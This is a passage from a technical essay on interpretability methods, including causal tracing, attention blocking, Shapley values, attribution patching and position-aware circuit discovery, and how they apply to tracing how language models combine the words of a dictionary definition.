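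Changing only "boundary" would also make the row for "surface" easier to interpret, because the embedding of "surface" would be the same in both runs. Any later-layer state at "surface" that helps to restore "edge" must then have received information about "boundary" through attention. A strong effect at "surface" would be direct evidence that the model combines the words before the end of the definition. The reverse test, changing only "surface" and restoring states at "boundary", is impossible in a GPT-style model because "boundary" comes first and cannot attend to later words.

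The experimenter could also adapt Stolfo and colleagues' control by pairing two definitions of "edge" that use different words and copying states between them. Copying states that represent particular words should disturb the answer more than copying states that represent the concept or the answer itself.

The measure used to score a patch also affects the results. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement, found circuits that were more alike across languages when it scored the contrast between two inflected forms than when it scored the whole target word. For definitions, the corresponding measure is the score of "edge" minus the score of "border", which is unaffected by anything that raises both scores equally.

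Finding enough matched prompts would be hard. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that many grammatical constructions have no close counterpart that differs in only one respect. For definitions, the replacement must also fit the grammar, have the right number of tokens and lead to a different one-token answer that the model knows. The definitions that meet all these conditions will probably be short and concern common things, so results from them may not apply to other definitions.

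Even a well-matched swap can change the meaning of more than one word. Replacing "river" with "savings" before "bank" changes the sense of "bank" but not its token. An effect at "bank" might come from this new sense rather than from a copy of the previous word. Changing a later word can't alter the states at earlier positions, but it can change how the model uses them at the final token. For instance, "face" has a different sense in "the face of a clock" than in "the face of a child".

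Single swaps also miss redundant words. In the earlier invented case where either half of a definition was enough, changing one half lowered the answer's probability only from 0.90 to 0.80. That leaves only 0.10 of probability for a trace to recover, and an experimenter might discard the prompt because the change seems to have no effect. The dependence appears only when the experimenter changes both halves together.

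## Dividing the credit among the words

A definition with ten content words contains 45 pairs, so swapping words pair by pair takes a long time, and testing larger groups as well takes even longer. Other methods score many words or internal states in one procedure. Researchers developed most of these methods for facts, sentiment or gender bias, so applying them to definitions involves some guesswork.

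### Blocking the route to the final token

A word can influence the answer only if attention carries information about it to the final token. Geva and colleagues tested words by cutting that connection. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Setting the score between a word and the final token to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so attention carries nothing directly from that word's position to the final token in that layer. The researchers did this in every attention head over nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J, and moved the window through the model to see where the answer's probability fell most.

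This removal test cuts a connection but leaves the states at the word intact. Every word's score therefore measures how much the final token depends on reading from that word's position in those layers.

Geva and colleagues also used blocking to find which words attention depends on to produce the answer. They converted each attention output at the final token into scores over the vocabulary and counted an extraction whenever the top token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of facts. Blocking the subject reduced the figure to 30.2%, and blocking everything outside the subject reduced it to 31.5%. These losses of 38.0 and 36.7 percentage points add up to 74.7, more than the 68.2 available, so for at least 6.5% of facts, blocking either group alone prevented the extraction. Those facts are counted in both losses, the same double counting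 that occurs when the answer depends on two content words together.

With definitions, the main worry is that information from one word can reach the final token through another. If attention in the early layers has already copied "boundary" to the position of "surface", blocking the final token's attention to "boundary" may barely affect the answer, while blocking its attention to "surface" almost eliminates it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since information can move between positions before the blocked layers, and they blocked several layers at once to reduce it. An experimenter could check for this indirect route by also blocking attention from "surface" to "boundary". If the model still gives the answer under the direct block alone but not under both blocks together, the information was probably travelling through "surface".

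Blocking a word also shifts its attention weight to the remaining words, because the weights still have to add up to one, so part of the loss may come from the extra attention to those words. The important layers may also differ between models. Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL.

### Splitting the answer's score

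Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, divide up the answer's score without removing anything. The final token's last vector is a sum of everything that the layers added to it, and the conversion from that vector to token scores is close to linear. Each attention head and MLP therefore makes a direct contribution to the score of "edge" or "Italy". A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits further:

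Contribution of position k through one head = (attention weight on k) × (score that the head's reading of k gives the answer)

They applied this to 106 prompts about ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mostly from the subject and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mostly from the relation and raise the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and many other countries. "Italy" scores highest because both groups of heads raise it.

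Chughtai and colleagues classify a head as a subject head if the subject's contribution is on average more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse holds, and a mixed head otherwise. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower the answer's score.

Subject heads also fire when their output is irrelevant to the question. A head that raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the question is which country Jordan is from. This suggests that much of the model's computation on these prompts consists of separate contributions to the answer that it adds together.

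A definition could work in the same way. "Boundary" might raise "edge", "border" and "limit", "surface" might raise "edge", "face" and "area", and "edge" would come out on top although no component ever combined the two words. Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example of how addition can do this. To decide whether a number is divisible by 6, a model could add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 in every case. The score is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 5. The interaction between the two tests is

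0.5 − (−0.5) − (−0.5) + (−1.5) = 0

and yet the answer is "true" only if the number passes both. Make the scores ten times as large and treat them as log-odds, and "true" has a probability of 0.993 when both tests succeed and 0.007 when only one does. On the probability scale the interaction is then 0.98. So a large interaction between "boundary" and "surface" in the probability of "edge" does not prove that the model combined their meanings before the final token.

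Splitting the credit by position can credit a word for information that came from earlier words, a weakness that matters more for definitions than for facts. One mixed head in Pythia-2.8b adds 0.52 to the score of "baseball" from the name Mike Trout and 0.60 from the words "plays the sport of". Those words are the same for every athlete, but when the subject is Tom Brady, the top token the same head takes from them is "football". Information about the athlete must already have reached those words.

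Chughtai and colleagues tested this in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where one head attends only to the relation words but still favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation words from attending to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every player. The contribution from a position can therefore come from words elsewhere in the prompt. They warn that the split may mislead in longer prompts, where models can store information on the tokens in between. In "the boundary of a surface", some of the score credited to "surface" may come from "boundary".

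The method also counts only what components write directly at the final token. An MLP that processes "boundary" in an early layer gets no credit, even if every later step depends on it.

The shares also vary with the question. Chughtai and colleagues cut the direct path from each group of components to the output and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. For questions about a landmark's country, cutting the subject heads raised the error by 250% and cutting the relation heads raised it by 710%. For questions about an athlete's sport, the figures were 17% and 254%. Averaging the shares over many definitions could hide differences this large.

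### Restoring or selecting states together

An experimenter can also go back to tracing and restore several states at once, instead of dividing up one run. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues did this in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* with Fakepedia, a dataset of paragraphs that contradict facts the model learned in training. One paragraph describes iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. The researchers asked whether traces differ between answers that follow the paragraph and answers that draw on those learned facts.

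They replaced the subject's tokens with a special end-of-text token, then restored the states at one token in all layers together. This takes one run per token instead of one for each layer of each token, so it was 48 times as fast in GPT-2 XL and 32 times as fast in LLaMA-7B. They argue that adding up the effects of restoring each state separately can't give the same result, because the states interfere with one another nonlinearly.

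When the models answered from memory, MLPs at the subject's last token had a large effect. When they followed the paragraph, no position stood out, and Monea and colleagues concluded that this processing is distributed. They also trained a classifier on the effects of hidden states, MLPs and attention, grouped by six kinds of position and without any detail about layers. It told the two kinds of answer apart in GPT-2 XL with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a classifier that used only the answer's probabilities in the undamaged and damaged runs.

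Grouping by token helps with content words, because each word gets one score that doesn't depend on the choice of layer. That score still includes any information the word's position has picked up from earlier words. Grouping doesn't solve the problem of the final token, whose hidden states still recover the whole loss on any prompt.

Low effects at every single position could mean that processing is distributed, with many positions each contributing a little, or that a few positions are needed together. The method can restore any set of states, even ones far apart, so an experimenter could test which is true by restoring two or three positions at once. For a definition with ten content words, testing every pair would take 45 runs.

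Larger sets need a search. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, look for the set of components that changes the output most when they replace its values with values from a second prompt. This is removing rather than restoring. Their algorithm gives each component a weight m between 0 and 1 and mixes the two values:

value used = (1 − m) × component's own value + m × value from the second prompt

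All the weights start at 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts them together to minimise

1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The λ₁ term favours small sets, and the λ₂ term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1 so that the algorithm ends with a definite choice. Yan and colleagues increase both penalties gradually, so the search can try different sets before settling on one. After each pass through the data, they keep the components with weights above 0.5, and they stop once the set is small enough.

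One of their tests changes "she" to "he" in sentences about people in various jobs. The effect is the relative rise in the odds of the less stereotyped continuation, so 0.20 means a rise of 20%. These are the results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads:

| Method | Minutes | Effect of 10% of heads | Effect of 40% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank heads by their single effects | 2.76 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
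| Add the best remaining head each time | 357.28 | 0.208 | 0.237 |
| Gradient search | 1.56 | 0.203 | 0.233 |

The gradient search comes close to the slow method in a fraction of the time. But its gain over ranking single heads is small at 10%, and the best head alone has an effect of 0.189. The other 37 or so heads add very little, so the joint search has few interactions to find in this test. Yan and colleagues found that other pairs of heads, in GPT-2 Small, had joint effects that differed from the sum of their single effects, some larger and some smaller.

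Their results for factual prompts are hard to use because they define the effect for these prompts as the fall in the answer's probability, which can't exceed 1, but report values from about 2 to more than 21,000.

Yan and colleagues select heads and neurons, not words. A version for words would run into another problem, because finding the most damaging set of words doesn't show how to divide the credit among them. In the invented example, removing "boundary" causes a drop of 0.86, and removing both words causes a drop of 0.88. A search for the most damaging set would choose "boundary" first and then find that "surface" adds only 0.02, even though removing "surface" alone causes a drop of 0.80.

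### Averaging over every order

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are a way to divide that credit. The method starts with every word damaged, restores the words one at a time, and measures how much each one raises the answer's probability. A word's gain depends on which words are already intact, so its Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders.

With two content words there are two orders:

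| Order of restoring | Gain from "boundary" | Gain from "surface" |
|---|---|---|
| "boundary", then "surface" | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| "surface", then "boundary" | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The two values add up to 0.88, the total effect. Each is the word's effect alone plus half of the 0.78 interaction, so "boundary" gets 0.08 + 0.39 and "surface" gets 0.02 + 0.39. The equal split is a convention that treats the words symmetrically.

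*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values as one member of a larger family. Another member, the Banzhaf value, gives every combination of the other words the same weight. With two words, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical. If an answer has a probability of 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word's Shapley value is 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4, so Banzhaf values need not add up to the total effect.

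Shapley values can hide whether parts of a definition are needed together or can replace each other. In the invented case where either half of a definition is enough, whichever half comes first gains 0.78 and the other gains 0.10, so each has a Shapley value of 0.44. The values for "boundary" and "surface" are similar, 0.47 and 0.41, although those words are both needed. The interactions differ clearly, at 0.78 for the two words and −0.68 for the redundant halves, so researchers should report interactions alongside the values for single words.

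The division of credit also depends on the scale. In log-odds, where the interaction is a smaller share of the total, restoring "boundary" alone gains 1.69 and restoring "surface" alone gains 0.71, and the Shapley values become 3.53 and 2.55. "Boundary" then gets 58% of the credit instead of 53%. The ranking of the words doesn't change here, but it could if their shares were closer.

### When there are too many combinations

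An exact calculation requires a run for every combination of intact and damaged words, or 2ⁿ runs for n words. The longest definitions that Aljaafari and colleagues kept have 25 words, which would take about 34 million runs. But "the boundary of a surface" has five words and takes only 32 runs, about a tenth of the 308 restorations in its hidden-state trace. With the same template and one token per word, the exact calculation takes fewer runs than a GPT-J trace for definitions of up to eight words. Keeping words such as "the" and "of" intact would make the calculation practical for longer definitions too.

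For long prompts, the simplest approach is to sample combinations of words. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures the influence of 100 adjectives on the answers to 285 questions, using 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations for each question. Even so, the main experiment took 57,000 runs per model, and all the experiments on five models took about 1.4 million. The sample was large enough to detect the adjectives with big effects, but it would be weak evidence for claims about small effects or particular groups of words.

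Interactions are harder to estimate because the number of possible groups grows so fast with the number of inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier methods for interactions worked only up to about 20 inputs. Their method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter and searching for those. With 100 inputs, it still needs around 20,000 runs to find groups of up to five.

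*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It relies on the observation that when a group of words has a large interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also among the most important ones. The method runs the model on randomly masked versions of the prompt, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's output from the pattern of masks, and reads the important groups from the trees. In tests that included film reviews of 256 to 512 words, its scores for groups of words predicted the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better on average than scores for single words did.

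Words that need each other can still fit this pattern, even though "boundary" and "surface" do little alone. Butler and colleagues measure a group's importance with Fourier coefficients, which average over all settings of the other words. In the invented example, the coefficients have sizes of 0.235 for "boundary", 0.205 for "surface" and 0.195 for the pair. The single words score highly because half of the average comes from cases in which the other word is intact. A search that only restored one word in a fully damaged prompt would not have these high scores as a clue.

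Thies and colleagues also fit decision trees, but then estimate what the trees missed. For interactions, they recommend this correction mainly for prompts with fewer than 30 inputs, because its random error grows quickly with the size of the groups. Dictionary definitions usually fall in that range. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than Butler and colleagues' method.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by using a nearest-neighbour model, which stores stretches of text with the tokens that followed them. Exact Shapley values are easy to calculate for such a model, but they may not match how the language model used each word.

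All of these methods work on the input, so a Shapley value of 0.47 for "boundary" doesn't show whether the model used the word in layer 3 or layer 20. Butler and colleagues describe finding the combinations of inputs that matter as a step before studying how a model computes with them.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Gradients make it possible to estimate the effect of every internal state at once. The gradient shows how fast the answer's score would change if a state changed slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this by the difference between the two runs:

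Estimated effect = gradient of the score × (undamaged state − damaged state)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all states, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. The estimate is first-order, meaning it extends the slope at one point as a straight line, so it is exact only if the score changes linearly between the damaged and undamaged states.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared such estimates with real patching in five model families. For the five components with the largest true effects, they reported the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also developed a correction that adds curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and applied it in several small steps. The table gives the error before correction and after a five-step correction.

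| Model | John and Mary task | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% → 18.0% | 68.7% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% → 2.9% | 41.6% → 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% → 6.6% | 51.7% → 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% → 3.5% | 53.2% → 48.7% |

The estimates are much worse for facts, and the correction helps much less. Part of the gap may come from how Zhang and Wang changed the prompts, since they swapped names in the John and Mary task but replaced one token with a random one in the factual prompts. Either way, the results are discouraging for definitions, because adding noise to a whole definition is probably a larger disturbance than changing one token.

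Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting a head or neuron alone can't show whether its estimate is reliable. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest screening all components with gradients, using the curvature to flag doubtful estimates, and correcting only those. For a trace of a definition, an experimenter could rerun the flagged cells with real restorations.

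Even perfect estimates for single states would miss the interaction between them. Suppose that b and s measure how intact "boundary" and "surface" are, from 0 to 1, and that the probability of "edge" is

P = 0.02 + 0.08b + 0.02s + 0.78bs

This matches all four measured values in the invented example. In the damaged run, where b and s are both 0, the slopes are 0.08 and 0.02, so the first-order estimate for restoring both words is 0.10 instead of 0.88. In the undamaged run, the slopes are 0.86 and 0.80, which add up to 1.66. Zhang and Wang's correction doesn't help here because it accounts for each component's curvature separately and leaves out the terms between pairs, which would take far more computation to calculate.

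A method called integrated gradients averages the slopes while b and s rise together from 0 to 1. Here it gives 0.47 and 0.41, the same as the Shapley values. The match depends on the simple formula above, and a real model's response to fading noise is likely to be less regular.

### Graphs of learned features

Attribution graphs apply the same linear reasoning to the whole path from one prompt to its answer. They rely on features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that a separate network has learned to pick out. These features often have a recognisable meaning. The graph links the prompt's tokens to the features active on that prompt, links those features to later ones, and ends at the answer. Each link has a weight for how much one item directly adds to the next. For "the boundary of a surface", a graph might show a path from "boundary" through a feature for outer limits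 to "edge", joined along the way by a second path from "surface".

A graph like this could show where the paths meet, which neither a Shapley value nor a trace of single states can do. But to keep the links linear, the method fixes the attention weights at their values on the original prompt. The graph then shows what the final token read from "boundary" but not why it attended to that word. If "surface" mainly directs attention to the right part of the definition, the graph may give it hardly any credit.

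The features also only approximate the model's computation. Whatever they miss enters the graph as unexplained error, and researchers usually prune weak links to make the graph readable. Zhang and Wang add that the nonlinear step that determines which features are active is another source of curvature, and they leave measuring its size to future work.

The weight on a link doesn't show whether the link is necessary. Suppose a feature becomes active only when its total input exceeds 1.5, and "boundary" and "surface" each supply 1. The feature needs both words, but the graph shows two equal links, which look like independent contributions. Researchers can detect this dependence by removing one word at a time and rerunning the model.

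### Words at the input, layers along the path

Asking whether "boundary" or the final token matters more does not make sense with any of these methods. Information about "boundary" has to pass through the final token to reach the answer, so the effects of the word and of the final token's state are largely the same effect measured at two points. Adding them counts that effect twice, and ranking them gives a result that depends on how many points the experimenter includes.

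For example, suppose the experimenter uses Shapley values to divide the credit among "boundary", "surface" and the final token's last hidden state. Restoring that state gives "edge" a probability of 0.90 regardless of what happens to the words. Then suppose the experimenter includes all of the final token's last ten hidden states, and each contains all the information needed for the answer.

| Candidates for credit | "boundary" | "surface" | Final token's states, in total |
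|---|---|---|---|
| The two words | 0.47 | 0.41 | not included |
| The two words and one state | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| The two words and ten states | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

Every row adds up to 0.88, and the model and prompt are the same throughout, but the words' share of the credit falls from 100% to about 2%. The 99% share of template words among Aljaafari and colleagues' top ten hidden states is suspect for the same reason.

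Comparisons work better between candidates at the same stage. Researchers can compare the input words "boundary" and "surface" by damaging them in different combinations. They can compare layers along the path by how much each adds to the recovery at the final token.

An experimenter could also combine the two. They would run the prompt with each combination of words intact and store the final token's state after a given layer. They would then put each stored state into the fully damaged run, record the probability of "edge", and calculate the words' Shapley values from these probabilities. At every layer, the Shapley values add up to the indirect effect of restoring the undamaged state there, so they divide the height of the final token's row among the words. The two words' values start at zero at the embedding and reach 0.47 and 0.41 after the last layer. In GPT-J, this would take 4 × 28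 = 112 restorations for two words and 32 × 28 = 896 for five.

When words depend on each other, a rise in one of these curves at a given layer doesn't always mean that the layer added information about that word. In the earlier example, "boundary" arrives at layer 12 and "surface" at layer 20. The value for "boundary" rises to only 0.08 at layer 12, then jumps to 0.47 at layer 20, although layer 20 adds nothing new about "boundary".

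## Repeating a trace with other settings, wordings and averages

Every division of credit starts from measured probabilities, which depend on how experimenters damage the prompt, which quantity they plot, how many layers they restore at once and which prompts they average. Experimenters often make these choices by habit. If changing one of them moves a bright cell in the plot, it is hard to treat that cell as the place where the model handles a concept.

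### Noise and token swaps

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) traced facts in GPT-2 XL using 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49%. Zhang and Nanda damaged the subject either by adding noise or by swapping in the subject of the partner prompt. Then they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time.

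The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, close to where Meng and colleagues had found a peak, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak, depending on the window size.

Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise peaks are illusory or inflated, and noise didn't always give the sharper peak in their tests. In one test, they gave GPT-J two worked arithmetic examples and then a new problem, damaged both of the new problem's operands with either noise or swaps, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the final token. Swaps gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, while swaps and noise gave nearly the same result for multiplication.

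Part of the gap for facts may arise because swaps and noise remove different information. After a swap to "Colosseum", the prompt is still about a famous building, so the restored state only has to supply which one. Noise hides both the kind of thing and its identity, so restoring states that carry only the kind can also help.

But noise also seems to disrupt how the model works internally. In the John and Mary task, GPT-2 Small uses attention heads at the final token that copy the name they attend to. On unaltered prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads kept the same pattern with the names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave one name 0.26 and the other 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name-copying heads' attention recovered the whole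 score gap between the names after the swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend swapping words where possible, and adding noise where no comparable words of the right length exist, as is often the case with definitions. Adding noise to a whole definition also puts several unfamiliar vectors into the model at once. Some of the recovery in such a trace could come from helping the model work normally again rather than from restoring anything specific to the concept.

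The results also depend on which words are damaged. Damaging the second "John" missed at least two of the three name-copying heads in every combination of damage and measure. Damaging the first "John" and "Mary" instead found all three in five of the six combinations, but none of the heads that steer them.

### Probability or a difference in scores

Most traces plot probabilities. An alternative is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, before it converts scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on their factual prompts by restoring MLPs at every token. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the result for the subject's last token by the result for its middle tokens:

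| Damage | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the subject's last token dominates on one scale and the middle tokens on the other, so the last token's importance relative to the rest of the name depends partly on the scale. The comparison adds up all layers, so it can't show whether the peak layer moves.

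Measuring effects in probability exaggerates the strongest states because of how scores are converted to probabilities. Suppose the damaged run gives the answer log-odds of −5, a probability of 0.7%. A restored state that adds 2 raises the probability to 4.7%, and one that adds 4 raises it to 26.9%. The second state has twice the effect on the log-odds but more than six times the effect on the probability. A trace of "the boundary of a surface" that measures probability could likewise exaggerate a difference between the two content words.

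Probability can also hide states that work against the answer, because it can't fall below zero. After the swap in the John and Mary task, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no restoration could lower it by more than that, and one of two heads known to oppose the right name went undetected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. They could then detect neither head using probability, but could still detect both using the logit difference. If noise reduces the probability of "edge" to 0.02, a state that opposes "edge" will seem to have almost no effect.

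The logit difference compares the right answer with a wrong one, and adding noise doesn't supply a wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda used the one from the matching swap. For "edge", an experimenter would have to choose among "border", "limit" and other words, and a state that helps distinguish "edge" from "border" may not help distinguish it from "limit".

Ratios also distort results. When Zhang and Nanda used Stolfo and colleagues' arithmetic measure with swaps, it produced an extremely sharp peak. They attributed the sharpness mainly to the measure's denominator, the right answer's probability in the damaged run, which is usually tiny after a swap.

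### Restoring several layers together

When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time at the subject's last token, the effect in GPT-2 XL peaked only weakly, at layer 15. They then compared restoring several neighbouring layers in a single run, as Meng and colleagues did, with restoring each of those layers in its own run and adding up the effects.

If the layers contributed independently on the scale of the plot, both methods would give the same peak. With noise and probability, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the other method's for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. So roughly 29% to 43% of the joint peaks' height came from restoring the layers together.

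Zhang and Nanda suggest that several layers may carry out an important step together, or that restoring a whole window stops damaged information from flowing through the layers inside it. Either way, the peak comes from restoring the whole window, and they advise trying single layers first. The early effect at "boundary" in Aljaafari and colleagues' traces comes from ten-layer windows, so it might be much weaker in any one layer.

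Changing two settings together can change most of the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines automated searches for circuits, the sets of connections that matter most for a task. In a Llama model that had to complete a range of years with a later year, the study changed how the search combined scores across prompts and which replacement values it used. The new circuit's overlap with the reference circuit was 0.086, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 16. The search estimates effects from gradients, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the estimates and would not arise with direct restoration.

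### The same fact in other words

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced two facts in GPT-2 XL with different wordings and recorded the layer that each trace singled out:

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
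| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 are identical up to and including "Tower". In GPT-2 XL, each state depends only on the words up to that point, so every undamaged state at the landmark's name is the same in both prompts. The four-layer difference must therefore come from how the model uses those states at later words, or from the random noise, rather than from how it processed the name.

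These are single examples, and the choice of best layer can easily change when neighbouring layers have similar effects. Benz and colleagues say that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model but did not reliably identify one layer. This inconsistency is a serious problem for a claim about layer 16, though only weak evidence against a claim about the middle layers.

At the level of single neurons, rewording changes much more. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, gave three models the same facts in several wordings. They used three versions of integrated gradients to find the MLP neurons that contributed most to each answer, then scored each fact:

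consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

In LLaMA3-8B, all three versions classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on a chosen threshold, but the scores are low. The inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B averaged 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts the neurons are associated with the question rather than the fact, which they call query localization. The three versions of the method could share an error, but an intervention supports the conclusion. The researchers erased the neurons found for one wording in LLaMA3-8B by setting their weights to zero, and the erasure scored 0.30 on other wordings for consistent facts but only 0.04 for inconsistent ones.

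This finding is compatible with a stable region in a causal trace. Two wordings could use different neurons in the same few layers, and restoring those layers would produce the same bright cell in both traces. But the finding rules out interpreting that cell as a fixed set of neurons that holds the fact.

More data would remove only some of this instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate the variation caused by drawing a new sample of similar prompts from that caused by rephrasing. Their improved search method greatly reduced the variation between samples. They attribute the variation from rephrasing to the model itself, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. Aljaafari and colleagues reworded their definitions, but a trace whose prompts all end in "is often referred to as:" may describe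 how a model handles that ending.

### Different routes to an answer

Averages hide another kind of variation when a model reaches its answers in different ways. Asked where Astrid Lindgren was born, a model may have learned the fact, or it may guess Sweden from a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built datasets called PrISM to separate such cases. They counted an answer as stable if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. The table describes their prompts and the MLP traces in GPT-2 XL:

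| Case | Prompts | Strongest MLP effects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Stable, correct answers about well-known subjects, with no detected shortcut | Last subject token, middle layers |
| Heuristics | Stable answers about invented names, with one detected shortcut | No decisive position |
| Guesswork | Answers of the right type that appear for only one wording | Final token, late layers |
| Generic completion | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | Final token, late layers |

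They then averaged a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The result looked like exact recall, with the peak at the subject's last token, although 67% of the prompts were heuristic prompts or guesses, which don't show this pattern on their own. Tests on two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

An ordinary average gives more weight to prompts with large effects. A prompt where noise lowers the answer's probability by 0.60 can contribute ten times as much as one where the drop is 0.06. Saynova and colleagues therefore divided each indirect effect by the total effect. This weakened the peak in the mixture but did not remove it.

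The cases differ in more than how the model reaches its answer. The recall prompts are about well-known subjects and the heuristic prompts are about invented ones, and the model's confidence probably differs too. When Saynova and colleagues selected low-probability predictions, the effects at the final token grew, so confidence may explain some of the contrast between recall and guesswork. Still, the traces differ enough that a small classifier given only trace values identified the right case for 72% to 78% of individual prompts, where chance would give 25%.

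Memorised phrases also seem to differ from recalled facts. In an informal comparison of about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL, useful information moved from the damaged token to the final token around layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk", around layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and around layers 25 to 35 for facts. The model also tended to be more confident about the phrases, which may explain part of the difference.

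A collection of dictionary definitions probably includes some that the model has read word for word, some that give the answer away through a single word, and some that require the model to combine several words. Keeping only the definitions that the model answers correctly does not separate these kinds. An experimenter could sort them before tracing by checking whether the model still answers correctly when the words are shuffled, one content word is removed, or the whole definition is reworded.

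### Lining up words by role

Tracing results are hard to average across definitions, even those a model handles in the same way, because the content words fall in different positions. The word for the broader class comes second in "the boundary of a surface" and fifth in "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa". Averaging by position splits an effect at that word across two rows, much as zero-padding scatters the effect at the final token. Counting positions from the end of the prompt would align the template but not the content words.

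Many automated circuit searches avoid the problem by adding up each connection's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this creates two other problems. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so a connection that scores 10 at one position and −9 at another totals 1 and looks unimportant. Small scores can also accumulate, so a connection that scores 1 at each of 12 positions outranks one that scores 10 at a single crucial word.

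They measured both problems on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small by checking how much the list of the top 1% of connections changed. Letting scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the list, compared with 3.9% when they only changed the sample of prompts. Adding up many small effects instead of taking the largest changed 17.5% of the list, compared with 3.6% when they only changed the sample.

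They solve this by dividing every prompt into spans with the same roles in the same order. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject role, although the second has more tokens. The method adds up the scores within each span, then averages over prompts. In two models and three tasks, the resulting circuits balanced small size and agreement with the full model better than circuits that ignored position. Language models could also define and apply the roles about as well as people could.

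For definitions, the roles could be the labels that Aljaafari and colleagues used, with the template and the final token as separate spans. Summing scores within a span would again favour long phrases, so an experimenter should also report the average per token.

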